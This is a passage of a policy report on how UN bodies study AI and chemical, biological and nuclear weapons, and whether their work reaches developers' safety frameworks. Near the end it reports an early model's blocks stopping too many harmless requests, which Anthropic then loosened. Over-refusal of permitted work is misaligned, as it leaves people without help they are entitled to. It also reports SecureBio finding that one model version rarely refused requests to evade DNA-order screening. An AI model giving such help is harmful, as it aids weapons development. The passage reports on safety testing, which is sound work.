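UNICRI reported that Burkina Faso presented its national action plan in October 2025. The country is an example of why AI may not be the first priority for many of the partners. It is a large gold producer, gold mines use cyanide, and jihadist groups operate in much of the countryside. A team there has good reason to worry about the theft of an ordinary industrial chemical before a new one designed with AI.

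### What happens in an exercise

Governments test their plans in tabletop exercises, where an organiser reads out a scenario in stages and officials say what they would do at each stage. Besides the 2026 one in Ukraine on prosecuting CBRN crimes, UNICRI lists one for Central Asia, Mongolia and Pakistan on preparedness and response.

Suppose an exercise starts with 30 people collapsing at a railway station. The fire service wants to wash down the platform at once, but the police need samples from it, and a prosecutor points out that a court may reject samples if nobody recorded who handled them. The organiser then adds that the nearest suitable laboratory is in another country. The officials may find that no law lets them send the samples across the border, and they can include that gap in the next action plan.

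An organiser could add AI to such an exercise at very little cost by using a convincing AI-generated video of the health minister telling people to run towards the gas. The team would have to decide who should deny it and how. UNICRI already teaches people how to respond to disinformation. It says it published a handbook on CBRN disinformation in January 2023 and held a training course on biological disinformation in December 2024. The handbook appeared about two months after the release of ChatGPT, so UNICRI probably wrote most of it before cheap text generators were widely available.

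### AI at the 2026 Academy

The partners meet at an event called the Academy, which UNICRI and the European Commission held for the third time in Turin from 8 to 12 June 2026. More than 250 people from over 70 countries attended. In its account of the week, UNICRI listed AI first among advances that create "new opportunities while also introducing complex challenges", ahead of biotechnology, 3D printing, autonomous systems and drones. It did not specify the opportunities or challenges.

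More than 30 companies, technology providers and public institutions showed equipment for detecting agents, decontaminating people and places, and managing emergencies. Participants also watched demonstrations of mobile laboratories, robots and virtual training. Some of this equipment may well contain AI. If so, the partner countries encounter AI mainly as a feature of products they might buy. UNICRI names the IAEA, the OPCW, INTERPOL, the World Health Organization and UNODA among the participants, but no AI safety institute.

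The Centres could nonetheless reduce the danger from AI without discussing it. If biosecurity experts are right that materials and practical skill are the main obstacles, secure storage for toxic chemicals and hospitals that can recognise nerve agent poisoning are useful whether or not an attacker used a chatbot. Detection equipment that tests only for known agents is the exception, because it may miss a newly designed one. A needs assessment could cover what the country's laboratories would do with a sample that matched nothing in their reference library.

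### The article on protein structures

UNICRI's one publication on AI and protein structures is "The Potential for Dual-Use of Protein-Folding Prediction", by Sterling Sawaya, Taner Kuru and Thomas A. Campbell. It appeared in UNICRI's magazine, *Freedom From Fear*, in the December 2021 issue on CBRN risk. As a magazine article, it is less formal than a research report.

The timing was good because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had released the code of AlphaFold 2 that July. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. A protein's shape largely determines what it can attach to, and many toxins do their damage by attaching to a particular molecule in the body.

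A medical researcher can use a predicted protein structure to study how a toxin attaches to its target and look for a drug that blocks it. Someone who wants to cause harm could use the same prediction to look for a change that leaves the toxin working but makes an antidote fail. AlphaFold 2 did not do the hardest parts of either job. The user had to supply the sequence, and a predicted structure does not show how poisonous a protein is, whether it is stable or how to produce it in quantity. Tools that propose new proteins have since taken over part of this work, so the subject is more pressing than when the article came out.

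Sawaya, Kuru and Campbell treat AI as a possible source of danger, while most of the issue covers practical matters such as hazardous waste, crime scenes and nuclear smuggling. Of its 24 items, only theirs and a short piece on AI governance by Prateek Sibal appear to be about AI. The article does not commit UNICRI to a position. UNICRI produces the magazine with Ghent University. Under the disclaimer in a later issue, *Is never again becoming time and again?* (2024), authors express their own views and not those of the UN.

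### The technology programme and weapons terrorism

UNICRI also has a programme called Security through Research, Technology and Innovation (SIRIO). Much of its work has been about supply chains. The related news UNICRI lists for it covers counterfeit goods, food fraud and precious metals, along with one report on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction.

SIRIO's staff researched that report for a joint project with UNCCT, which also had Saudi support. According to UNICRI's *Launch of the Report "Advances in Science and Technology…"* (2021), they wanted to understand how someone could misuse technology to develop and use these weapons, and to find technology that would help governments prevent it. AI could have fitted both aims, but UNICRI did not mention AI when it described SIRIO's interests. It listed augmented and virtual reality, big data, biotechnology, nanotechnology, 3D printing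 and blockchain.

AI had a small part in the plans. The staff intended to write risk scenarios based on case studies, and UNICRI gave three examples: the misuse of gene editing, drones that deliver a chemical or biological agent, and cyberattacks in which AI produces advanced malware. Such a cyberattack could be very serious at a chemical plant, but it is a different danger from a model that helps someone design a chemical agent.

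The recommendations were for governments. UNICRI planned to follow the scenarios in 2020 by helping states choose technical solutions, and it presented the finished report on 25 June 2021 to more than 200 people from governments, international organisations, universities and companies. Terrorists had used chemical weapons in Iraq well before chatbots were available to help them. At the launch, which Iraq co-organised and UNICRI's *Science, Technology and Innovation* (2021) describes, Iraq's non-proliferation chief, Mohsin Oleiwi Abdul Kadhim, said that toxic chemicals had caused more than 2,500 casualties in a single attack during the fight against Islamic State.

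### Resolution 1540

Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is the strongest legal basis for UNICRI's work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It binds every UN member, including countries that have not joined the treaties on these weapons. To keep the weapons from terrorists, criminals and others who do not act for a state, governments must outlaw attempts to acquire them, track sensitive materials, protect the places that hold those materials, and control exports and borders.

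The resolution does not mention AI, but a government could apply parts of it to AI. It covers materials and also any technology included in a treaty or a country's own control list. A state could add certain biological design models to its list and require their developers to guard them. This would work fairly well for a model on a company's servers, but not for one that thousands of people had already downloaded. The resolution also calls on states to work with companies and explain their obligations to them, which gives a government a reason to visit a small biotechnology firm that has never thought about weapons.

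In a speech to the Security Council's 1540 Committee, UNICRI (2024) described the Centres, its programmes against nuclear smuggling and chemical terrorism, and its work on the financing of weapons programmes, but did not raise the issues above. It also promoted the *1540 Compass*, an online journal that the University of Georgia founded in 2012 and UNICRI revived in 2024.

UNICRI's CBRN staff have come closest to dealing with AI in the journal *1540 Compass*. Its editor-in-chief, Francesco Marelli, heads the CBRN unit, and the US State Department was funding the journal in 2024, according to UNICRI's *Third issue of 1540 Compass* (2024). For the fourth issue, UNICRI suggested eight technology topics, including "the intersection of artificial intelligence with WMDs". It invited officials, researchers and companies to submit articles of up to 1,500 words with practical advice and policy recommendations.

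UNICRI's *Fourth issue of 1540 Compass* (2025), published in May, covers AI's role in helping people outside governments obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also covers how AI and encryption can reduce risks and help states comply with Security Council Resolution 1540. For example, a customs service with few specialists might use a language model to pick out cargo descriptions that resemble items on the control list, for an officer to check.

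The journal suits advice of that kind because its readers are mainly the people who apply the resolution. However, 1,500 words leave little room for the evidence needed to settle how much AI helps an attacker. The opinions in the journal are those of its authors, so UNICRI still has no detailed position of its own on AI and CBRN weapons.

### Whether the AI and CBRN staff work together

UNICRI's AI and CBRN specialists seem to work largely apart. The AI specialists belong to its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague, while the CBRN work is run from Turin. The website lists new technology and CBRN risk as separate priorities, and the publications are divided the same way.

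| Publication | Date | Produced by | Place of AI | Place of CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of terrorist use of AI | 2021 | UNICRI and UNCCT | Main subject | Under 2 of 58 pages |
| Report on weapons terrorism | June 2021 | SIRIO, with UNCCT | Malware in one planned scenario | Main subject |
| Magazine issue on CBRN risk | December 2021 | UNICRI and Ghent University | 2 of 24 items | Main subject |
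| Survey on police use of AI | November 2024 | Centre for AI and Robotics | Main subject | Not a subject |
| Fourth issue of the *Compass* | May 2025 | CBRN unit | A main theme | Main subject |

UNICRI says it launched the report on weapons terrorism on 25 June 2021, held an event on AI and terrorism on 29 June and published its guide to countering terrorism online with AI on 30 June. Its studies of weapons terrorism and of terrorist use of AI had the same UN partner and the same Saudi support, but neither was a study of how AI might help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction. UNICRI lists both under SIRIO on its website, which suggests that it saw a connection between them.

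Little has changed since then. In 2026, the first pages of UNICRI's two CBRN listings held 19 different items, dated from 2021 to July 2026, and none had AI in its title. The recent ones include training in undercover work against nuclear smugglers and advice on communicating during a chemical or biological incident. Under AI, UNICRI lists training for judges from Qatar, a toolkit for police, a project on monitoring crowds and a workshop for secondary school pupils. UNICRI reports that it questioned 670 people on six continents over eight months for its survey on police use of AI.

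Titles and lists can miss informal help, such as a CBRN officer calling a colleague in The Hague with a question about AI. The AI Centre's head, Irakli Beridze, also knows about weapons from his earlier work at the OPCW. But a joint project of any size between the two teams would probably have produced a report or course covering both subjects.

The separation is partly a sensible division of labour. A police force that wants to use facial recognition lawfully and a country that needs a decontamination unit have asked for different kinds of help, and UNICRI can provide both. Donors also fund particular projects, which helps keep the work separate. But the EU paid for both the police survey and the Centres, so it could ask the two teams to work together.

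The best argument for having the AI and CBRN staff work together is De Meo's 2021 complaint that specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks too often study them in isolation. The AI staff could write a scenario for the Centres' exercises, and the CBRN staff could check whether it was realistic. The focal points could also warn one another when a popular chatbot gives dangerous answers about toxins. None of the network's regions includes the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based, so somebody would still have to pass the warning on to the company.

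## Who reads the research, and what was done with its recommendations

The three bodies write mainly for governments. UNIDIR describes its role as advising states of all sizes, and its staff brief every UN regional group four times a year. UNICRI says it chose its priorities for 2023 to 2026 after consulting governments, UN bodies, academics and non-governmental organisations, among others. Boulanin and colleagues wrote the UNODA and SIPRI project's report for people involved in the General Assembly's First Committee, the REAIM summits on military AI, the ITU's AI for Good summits and the UN's new scientific panel on AI. They hoped it would also be useful to AI practitioners. They do not name the meetings of the biological or chemical weapons treaties, where a reader could most directly act on findings about those weapons.

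### What the institutes count

Of the three bodies, UNIDIR publishes the most detailed figures on its audience. In 2025 its websites had 925,000 views from 193 countries, and 21,000 people took part in its events in person or online, more than twice as many as in 2024. About three in ten of them attended the AI conference in March, where CBRN weapons were a very small part of the programme.

UNIDIR's two policy portals, on AI and on cybersecurity, had more than 60,000 views from more than 55,000 users. That is about 1.1 views per user, so most visitors seem to have looked at only one page. One page may be enough for a diplomat checking another country's AI policy, but the figures do not suggest that most visitors read the portals closely.

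UNICRI's *Briefing by the Acting Director* (2025) told ECOSOC that the institute had trained almost 6,000 practitioners and published more than 30 reports in two years. Attending a training is better evidence that someone absorbed the material than downloading a report. But CBRN weapons were not among the report subjects the acting director highlighted, which included critical minerals, prisons, online extremism and AI-generated child exploitation.

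### What governments have used

A citation in an official document is stronger evidence, and UNIDIR has several from 2025. The Secretary-General acknowledged UNIDIR's data on arms flows in a report to the Security Council, and cited its surveys of armed groups in a report on women, peace and security. The *SIPRI Yearbook*, a Nigerian ministry and an academic journal also cited the surveys. UNIDIR's research on small armed sea drones led to a proposal to change what states report to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, where governments declare their weapons exports and imports.

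None of the citations that UNIDIR lists is for work on AI and CBRN weapons, but this is weak evidence of neglect because diplomats rarely footnote their speeches. A delegate might use what they learned about protein-design models at a UNIDIR session for years without mentioning the institute. UNIDIR says that the working group on the Biological Weapons Convention and its members praised its support in 2025. That support included events, briefings and a five-month course for 25 diplomats and scientists, so some of the people negotiating over a science body for the convention have probably learned from UNIDIR directly.

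UNIDIR's AI staff also have access to senior officials. In 2025 the institute briefed members of the Security Council on AI at an Arria-formula meeting, which is informal and produces no decisions. In 2026 Ioana Puscas briefed the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters on confidence-building measures for AI, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026). The board is spending two years on confidence-building measures and will finish its recommendations in June 2027. If it recommends one for AI, there will be a visible link between Puscas's project and official advice. The board is a sympathetic audience, though, because its members are also UNIDIR's trustees.

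Governments have also praised the institutes in general terms. In 2024 the General Assembly recognised UNIDIR's "significant contribution" to thinking on disarmament, according to UNIDIR (2025). ECOSOC passed a resolution on UNICRI's work in June 2023, the first of its kind since the institute's creation in 1968. It passed another in June 2025 with the support of Italy, which hosts the institute, according to UNICRI (2025). Such resolutions help an institute raise money, but they are not evidence that the governments voting for them have read the institute's studies.

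### An old study in the news

The 2021 study of terrorist use of AI had readers outside government within a year. *Safeguarding Against the Misuse and Abuse of Artificial Intelligence* (Pauwels, 2022), a brief for the Global Center on Cooperative Security, cites it in arguing that AI was a logical next step for terrorists. Pauwels's main concerns include surveillance and the profiling of ethnic groups. The brief also cites a 2021 report by two UN bodies on drones that could use facial recognition to attack particular communities.

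Journalists were still citing the study after its evidence had aged. On 27 June 2025 the Indian newspaper *Business Standard* published Koithara's article *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'*, which called the study a new report from May 2025 without explaining where that date came from. The study's copyright page gives the year as 2021, and Pauwels had cited it with that date three years before the article.

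Koithara reported that 44 per cent of 27 experts considered AI-based terrorism "very likely" and that no confirmed case had yet emerged. The experts had answered in February 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but because of the mistake a reader would have taken both findings as current in mid-2025. The article also says that the report urges immediate global action. UNICRI and UNCCT did advise caution, but they rated terrorists' technical capability as low and warned against exaggerating the threat.

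Fox News gave no date for the UN report. Its article carries a photograph from July 2024, so it probably appeared at least three years after the report. The article says that the UN report "backs up" a study by a NATO centre and the US Army War College, then says that "the study" covers malicious uses of ChatGPT. Those uses must come from the military study, since the UN report is older than ChatGPT, but a hurried reader could easily attribute them to the UN.

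Neither article mentions the study's short passage on biological weapons, so neither spread alarm about them. But both show how long a UN report can circulate as if it were current. UNICRI and UNCCT could reduce this problem with little effort by adding a dated note to the study's web page listing the judgements that no longer hold.

### What the bodies asked for

The table compares nine recommendations or commitments from the main projects. The fourth column shows whether an outsider could tell if each one had been carried out.

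| Who asked | Addressee | Action | Can an outsider check it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres, 2018 | Himself, in practice UNODA | Encourage responsible innovation among scientists and companies | No, it has no target or deadline | Workshops, a teaching project and a handbook |
| UNICRI and UNCCT, 2021 | Nobody named | Monitor how terrorists adopt AI | Partly | UN experts report on Islamic State and al-Qaida |
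| UNICRI and UNCCT, 2021 | Nobody named | Tell researchers about misuse from the start of their work | Partly | UNODA and SIPRI ran five student workshops |
| UNIDIR, 2024 | UNIDIR | Write a lexicon of military AI terms | Yes | Still only planned in June 2026 |
| UNIDIR, 2024 | States | Consider confidence-building measures for AI | No, the choice of measures is open | An advisory board is studying them until June 2027 |
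| UNODA and SIPRI project, 2025 | Academic leaders | Count responsible innovation in promotions | Yes, at any one university | Not known |
| UNODA and SIPRI project, 2025 | UN scientific panel on AI | Keep peace and security on its agenda | Yes | Outcome not known; the mandate excludes military uses |
| UNODA and SIPRI project, 2025 | UNODA and other UN bodies | Form a joint working group across the weapons treaties | Yes | Outcome not known; Guterres had proposed dropping two related UNODA posts |
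| UNIDIR and the UN human rights office, 2026 | Suppliers of military AI | Follow a voluntary framework | Not until the text is final | Still in draft in June 2026 |

The vague recommendations appear to have been followed most often only because almost any activity satisfies them. UNICRI and UNCCT's terrorism study suggested teaching researchers about misuse, and UNODA and SIPRI later did so. But UNODA had been running its own small pilots and had a mandate from the 2018 agenda, and there is no sign that it acted because of the study.

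Four of the nine recommendations are specific enough to check, and three of those are for a UN body to carry out itself. UN staff may find it easier to be precise with colleagues than with governments that fund them or companies that can ignore them. Only the proposal for a working group is directly about the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

### The scientific panel's agenda

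Boulanin and colleagues see the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as the main way of making states aware of AI's risks. They recommend making peace and security a standard item on its agenda. This would require very few resources and would give governments without their own experts a regular account of the evidence.

The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. The panel can study terrorists' misuse of civilian models, but it would have to leave AI in nuclear command to others.

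The panel could therefore adopt most of the recommendation for biology and chemistry, but very little of it for nuclear weapons. It would help if the panel listed the misuse of civilian AI for weapons as a separate subject, because "peace and security" is so broad that members could discuss only disinformation and say they had covered it.

### Coordination across the treaties

The proposed working group is meant to deal with an issue that, according to Boulanin and colleagues, "falls between institutional chairs" at the UN. They note that parties to the chemical and biological treaties, and the staff who serve them, have already begun discussing AI misuse with experts and companies, though each treaty has its own discussion.

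A little coordination happens anyway. UNIDIR's August 2026 meeting on a science body for the Biological Weapons Convention included speakers from other scientific advisory bodies. According to the United Nations, the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters heard about science and technology under several treaties during its 2024–2025 programme. At its two sessions in 2026, it heard from the IAEA on nuclear plants in war zones, UNODA on the Biological Weapons Convention, and Puscas on AI. So at least one group hears about all these subjects, but it advises the Secretary-General and does not run the treaties.

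A permanent working group would need staff, and UNODA has been losing them. It had planned two new posts for 2026 to deal with the risks from rapid scientific advances and from weapons of mass destruction, and the people in them would have been obvious candidates to run the group. In the UN's 2025 revised budget estimates, Guterres proposed abolishing both posts before they were filled. He said UNODA would use non-staff resources to fill gaps in knowledge where possible. Guterres made the cut before Boulanin and colleagues published their proposal for the group in November 2025, so he was not rejecting their idea, but he made it harder to carry out.

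### Monitoring terrorists' use of AI

The UN team that monitors sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida now reports on terrorists' use of AI, which is part of what UNICRI and UNCCT recommended in their 2021 study. But the team had commented on these groups' technology before the study, so it would probably have covered AI without the recommendation.

The team's remit is also too narrow for CBRN risks. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had no connection with al-Qaida, and a similar group or a lone chemist today would fall outside the team's work. Proper monitoring would have to cover groups and individuals of every ideology and include what AI companies see in their users' requests.

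UNCCT's parent body, the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT), would be a natural choice to do this monitoring. Under the same budget proposal, however, its regular-budget posts would fall from 60 to 48, and it would limit its specialised help to the most urgent needs. UNOCT says that voluntary contributions allow it to provide technical help to governments, so a donor could still pay for a monitoring project. But project grants are temporary, and monitoring is useful only if somebody repeats it every year.

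### Who pays, and what they pay for

Donors decide much of what the three bodies study because they pay for particular projects. UNIDIR had 44 donors in 2025, according to its *Funding and support*, but the EU and Germany together provided more than a third of its voluntary contributions, at about $2 million each. The United States gave about $150,000 and China $20,000, so the two countries with the most advanced AI industries have little financial influence over UNIDIR's research on AI.

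UNICRI's acting director described the institute as "exclusively voluntary funded", and a donor can define its work closely. For example, Global Affairs Canada's *Grants and Contributions* describes a grant for workshops and exercises on investigating and trying chemical crimes, for security staff, judges and prosecutors in Ukraine and Moldova. The expected result is that both countries can handle CBRN crimes, including trafficking. This is sensible help for a country at war and its neighbour, but trainers who wanted to spend a day on AI would have to show that it helped the two countries handle those crimes.

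Donors could also use this influence to widen the research. The EU was UNIDIR's largest donor in 2025 and paid for the UNODA and SIPRI teaching project and UNICRI's CBRN Centres. So it is the funder best placed to ask all three bodies for a joint study of AI and CBRN weapons, and it could write that request into its next grants.

### The budget cuts of 2025 and 2026

The UN ran short of money in early 2025, and Guterres began the UN80 reform programme to cut costs and merge functions. In December 2025 the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7 per cent less than for 2025, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). This was about $200 million more than Guterres asked for under UN80, so some of the posts he proposed to cut may have survived. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects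 Deep Cuts* nonetheless reports that the budget largely follows his proposals, which included cutting almost 19 per cent of staff posts.

UNODA depends on this budget more than the two institutes do. Under the proposal, it would go from 73 posts to 58, partly because three posts would move to another department. It also planned to shorten and simplify some of its publications, change how often they come out, and publish its *Disarmament Yearbook* later than usual, so governments would have less to read from UNODA on any subject. The cuts did not end the AI teaching project, because the EU had paid for it. But that funding ran out on 31 March 2026, when UNODA had fewer staff of its own to continue the work.

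A 20 per cent cut to UNIDIR's grant from the regular budget would directly cost it only about $157,000. The grant was about $786,000 in 2025, some 6 per cent of UNIDIR's revenue, and nearly all of it pays for the director and the executive officer. UNIDIR argued for an exemption. Its projections for 2026 include $771,000 under the heading that covers this grant, so it seems to have expected to avoid most of the cut.

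Donor funding is the bigger worry. UNIDIR's total revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025, while its spending rose slightly. On cautious assumptions, it expects to spend $4.2 million more than it receives in 2027, which would use up about 40 per cent of its reserves. It has stopped creating posts, left the deputy director's job vacant and given its contractors no pay rise for 2026. UNIDIR admits that these measures make it harder to keep its best people. The problem may be worst in AI, where a good researcher can earn far more at a company.

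UNICRI receives no grant from the regular budget, so cuts to that budget would not reduce its grant income, but it has no other funding to rely on if donors withdraw. UNIDIR found many governments more cautious about funding in 2025, and UNICRI relies on some of the same governments.

The reforms could also change how the bodies relate to one another. In May 2025 PassBlue (2025), a news site that covers the UN, posted a confidential UN memo that listed options for restructuring. One option was a single peace and security department that would include UNODA, the Office of Counter-Terrorism and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. It would have put specialists in weapons and in terrorism under the same management, which could have helped them study AI's effect on both. In September 2026, according to the UN System Staff College (UNSSC), the General Assembly approved the college's merger with UNITAR,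 the institute where UNIDIR began in 1980.

UNIDIR remains separate, but it has agreed to align its plans more closely with UNODA's while keeping the autonomy its statute guarantees. Closer planning could prevent the two from duplicating work on AI and might give the treaty working group a research staff. It could also make UNIDIR's researchers more careful about criticising governments.

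## Whether the research reaches AI developers

AI developers' safety frameworks affect what a chatbot will answer, so they are an obvious place to look for signs that developers have used research from UNIDIR, UNODA or UNICRI.

### A search of the developers' documents

OpenAI has two sets of rules. It uses the older one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), to decide whether a model needs extra protection before release. It published the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its changes to the policy since 2023.

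| Document | Date | UN bodies or SIPRI | Weapons treaties | Outside organisations named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | 28 May 2026 | None | None | Frontier Model Forum, US government, European Commission, METR, the US standards agency NIST |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, main text | 15 April 2025 | None | None | Frontier Model Forum, US government, Anthropic, Meta |
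| Anthropic, log of policy changes | 26 May 2026 | None | None | None with weapons expertise |

Anthropic's log only summarises changes, so a blank there is weaker evidence than a blank in OpenAI's frameworks. The table covers only these two companies, but Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also have frameworks. Of these, Microsoft's would be the most likely to mention the UN research, because Microsoft pays for some of UNIDIR's work.

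OpenAI's omission of this research is more telling because the company credits others, including competitors. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced how it chooses which dangers to track. In its 2026 framework, it credits METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with first proposing policies of this kind. OpenAI also uses an American standard for a catastrophic biological weapon, comparing a possible new agent with those in the most dangerous class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

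The research could have influenced AI developers without being cited. Both frameworks are short, and OpenAI does not publish most of the reasoning behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic staff also talked to UNODA and SIPRI, and may have remembered something useful without knowing which paper it came from. Even a citation would be weak evidence of influence, since companies can cite a report they have barely read. A company changing a test or a safeguard because of a UN study would be better evidence, but none of the three documents records such a change.

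### Whom developers ask about weapons

OpenAI says it takes advice, where appropriate, from academics, independent specialists, the Frontier Model Forum, the US government, the European Commission and other government agencies. It does not name a UN body in this list, and "other government agencies" probably does not cover one.

National institutes do some of the most sensitive work. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had spent more than a year helping to test what OpenAI's models could do in chemistry and biology. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute began trying to break the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI said it formed these partnerships because "allied governments" bring expertise in machine learning, national security and measurement.

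Assessing nuclear risk depends even more on governments, because much of the knowledge is secret. OpenAI says researchers need a classified setting to fully study how AI might help someone build a nuclear weapon, and it plans to consult US national security officials on how to assess the risk. UNIDIR's researchers can explain how a false alarm might start a war, but they cannot replace those officials because they work from public sources and cannot check whether a model's answer about a warhead is right.

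Private groups supply the tests for biology. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes using several versions of the model, including one without any biological safeguards. That version matters because testing a model that refuses to answer shows how well the refusals work, but not what the model knows.

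With the filters off, the model scored about 61 per cent on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with 21.6 per cent for human experts. The score leaves out questions the model refused, so it does not show how much help an ordinary user would get.

SecureBio also found a fault in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI fixed it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help get around that screening. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and adds separate filters that block harmful exchanges. With the filters off, this version refused only 2.1 per cent of the test's requests, although earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The filters had blocked all the requests throughout, but a user might trick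 a filter, and OpenAI may switch filters off for customers it trusts.

SecureBio received the model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after testing began. UNODA and SIPRI published their policy report three years after the EU agreed to fund their project. Their project had a different purpose, but a developer with three weeks to find faults in a model needs testers who already have the questions and the experts' scores.

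Other contributors give AI developers data that no UN study contains. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that seven academics gave OpenAI 21 unpublished experimental results. OpenAI used them to test whether the model could predict results it could not have learned in training. A firm called Sequitur Research used harmless organisms to test how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could do alone.

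These arrangements make testers depend on the company for access, a weakness the UN bodies do not share. OpenAI decides whether to ask for outside help, whom to ask and how long they get, and it commits to outside testing only "when available and feasible". SecureBio chose its own methods and has published unflattering results. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that an earlier OpenAI model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology questions, while the best models refused over 90 per cent. Still, a tester who annoys a company could lose early access to its models. UNIDIR does not need that access, so it can criticise a company's methods more freely, though with less direct knowledge of them.

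### How OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 needed biological safeguards

OpenAI ranks dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical", and a model that reaches either level needs strong safeguards before release. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had reached High in biology and chemistry. The steps below come from OpenAI's 2025 framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026, after an upcoming model came close to Critical for cyberattacks. Some details may have changed by November, but OpenAI was still using the same two levels.

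OpenAI first describes who might cause severe harm and how AI would help them. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, approves the description. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", someone with basic technical training, who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI measures that help against the tools people had in 2021, so the threshold does not rise as other companies release better chatbots.

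A UN report could have been most useful here, because OpenAI has to judge which attackers are plausible and what is holding them back, and these questions are more about terrorists, laboratories and past weapons programmes than about AI. UNICRI's staff also work with countries where dangerous industrial chemicals are easier to steal than in California. Where a group can easily get the material, a model's explanation of how to use it may add more danger than it would elsewhere. UNICRI could describe such differences to developers in general terms without identifying poorly secured sites.

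**Testing the model.** OpenAI then runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses. Specialists wrote the biology tests to cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. OpenAI decides beforehand what score should count as a warning. The UN studies contain no test questions or scores, so they could have contributed little to this step. The closest thing to test material is the map of hypothetical weapons programmes that VERTIC and King's College London presented at a UNIDIR event in August 2026. OpenAI could have used it to check whether its five stages left anything out.

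OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads the scores in a Capabilities Report. It can decide whether the model has reached a level or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study. The High decision for GPT-6.2 was probably easy. OpenAI had already treated a much earlier product as High in July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, and it says it has sometimes assumed that a model is over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

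It was harder to judge whether GPT-6.2 had reached Critical, the rating for a model that can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole engineering process without a person. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to stop developing such a model until it has worked out suitable safeguards. Mowshowitz reports that the new models did slightly worse than before on the tests for High and slightly better overall on those for Critical. He doubts they deserved the higher rating but is not confident. A UN report would hardly have settled this, because the answer depends on new test results for one particular model.

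OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report that lists the ways someone could use the model to cause harm, the protection against each and the estimated remaining risk. The company can argue that users cannot trick the model into helping, that monitoring will catch anyone who does, or that only trustworthy people have access.

The UN bodies could help with the last of these. A company in San Francisco may struggle to tell whether a laboratory in Central Asia asking about a pathogen is genuine, but UNICRI works with officials in 63 countries who could often find out. OpenAI already gives vetted developers and US government partners special access to its biology model for defensive work, as described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. A UN body could help public health laboratories elsewhere get similar access, though it would need to be careful about vouching for anyone.

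OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends a decision, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The group may first ask outside specialists for their opinion, and OpenAI notes that they need not be AI experts. A UNIDIR biologist or a former weapons inspector could fill this role well.

A UN report could therefore have significantly changed the description of the threat and the rules on access, and a UN expert could have advised on the final decision. The report would have had to arrive long before the tests began, because once SecureBio had the model, OpenAI had no time to reconsider its description of a plausible terrorist.

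### What Anthropic's decisions add

Anthropic uses a similar scheme with different names. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, which means replacing the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. It therefore kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

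Anthropic says it set the second threshold there because a shortage of rare expert talent is "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". Historians and former inspectors can test that claim against past weapons programmes. The threshold is in the right place if those programmes failed for lack of a few key people. But if they failed mostly because of bad management or because nobody could grow the agent in quantity, a model that replaces a brilliant scientist might matter less than Anthropic thinks. UNIDIR's weapons specialists could write a useful paper on this without access to an AI model.

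Anthropic could have used such a paper in May 2026, when it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The company's log lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026. Frequent revision gives outsiders more chances to influence the rules, but a UN report criticising one version may come out after the next has replaced it. A paper on the history of weapons programmes would go out of date much more slowly.

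Anthropic also has to decide how much legitimate science its safeguards may block. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they had stopped too many harmless requests. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Biomedical organisations can apply to use a version with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

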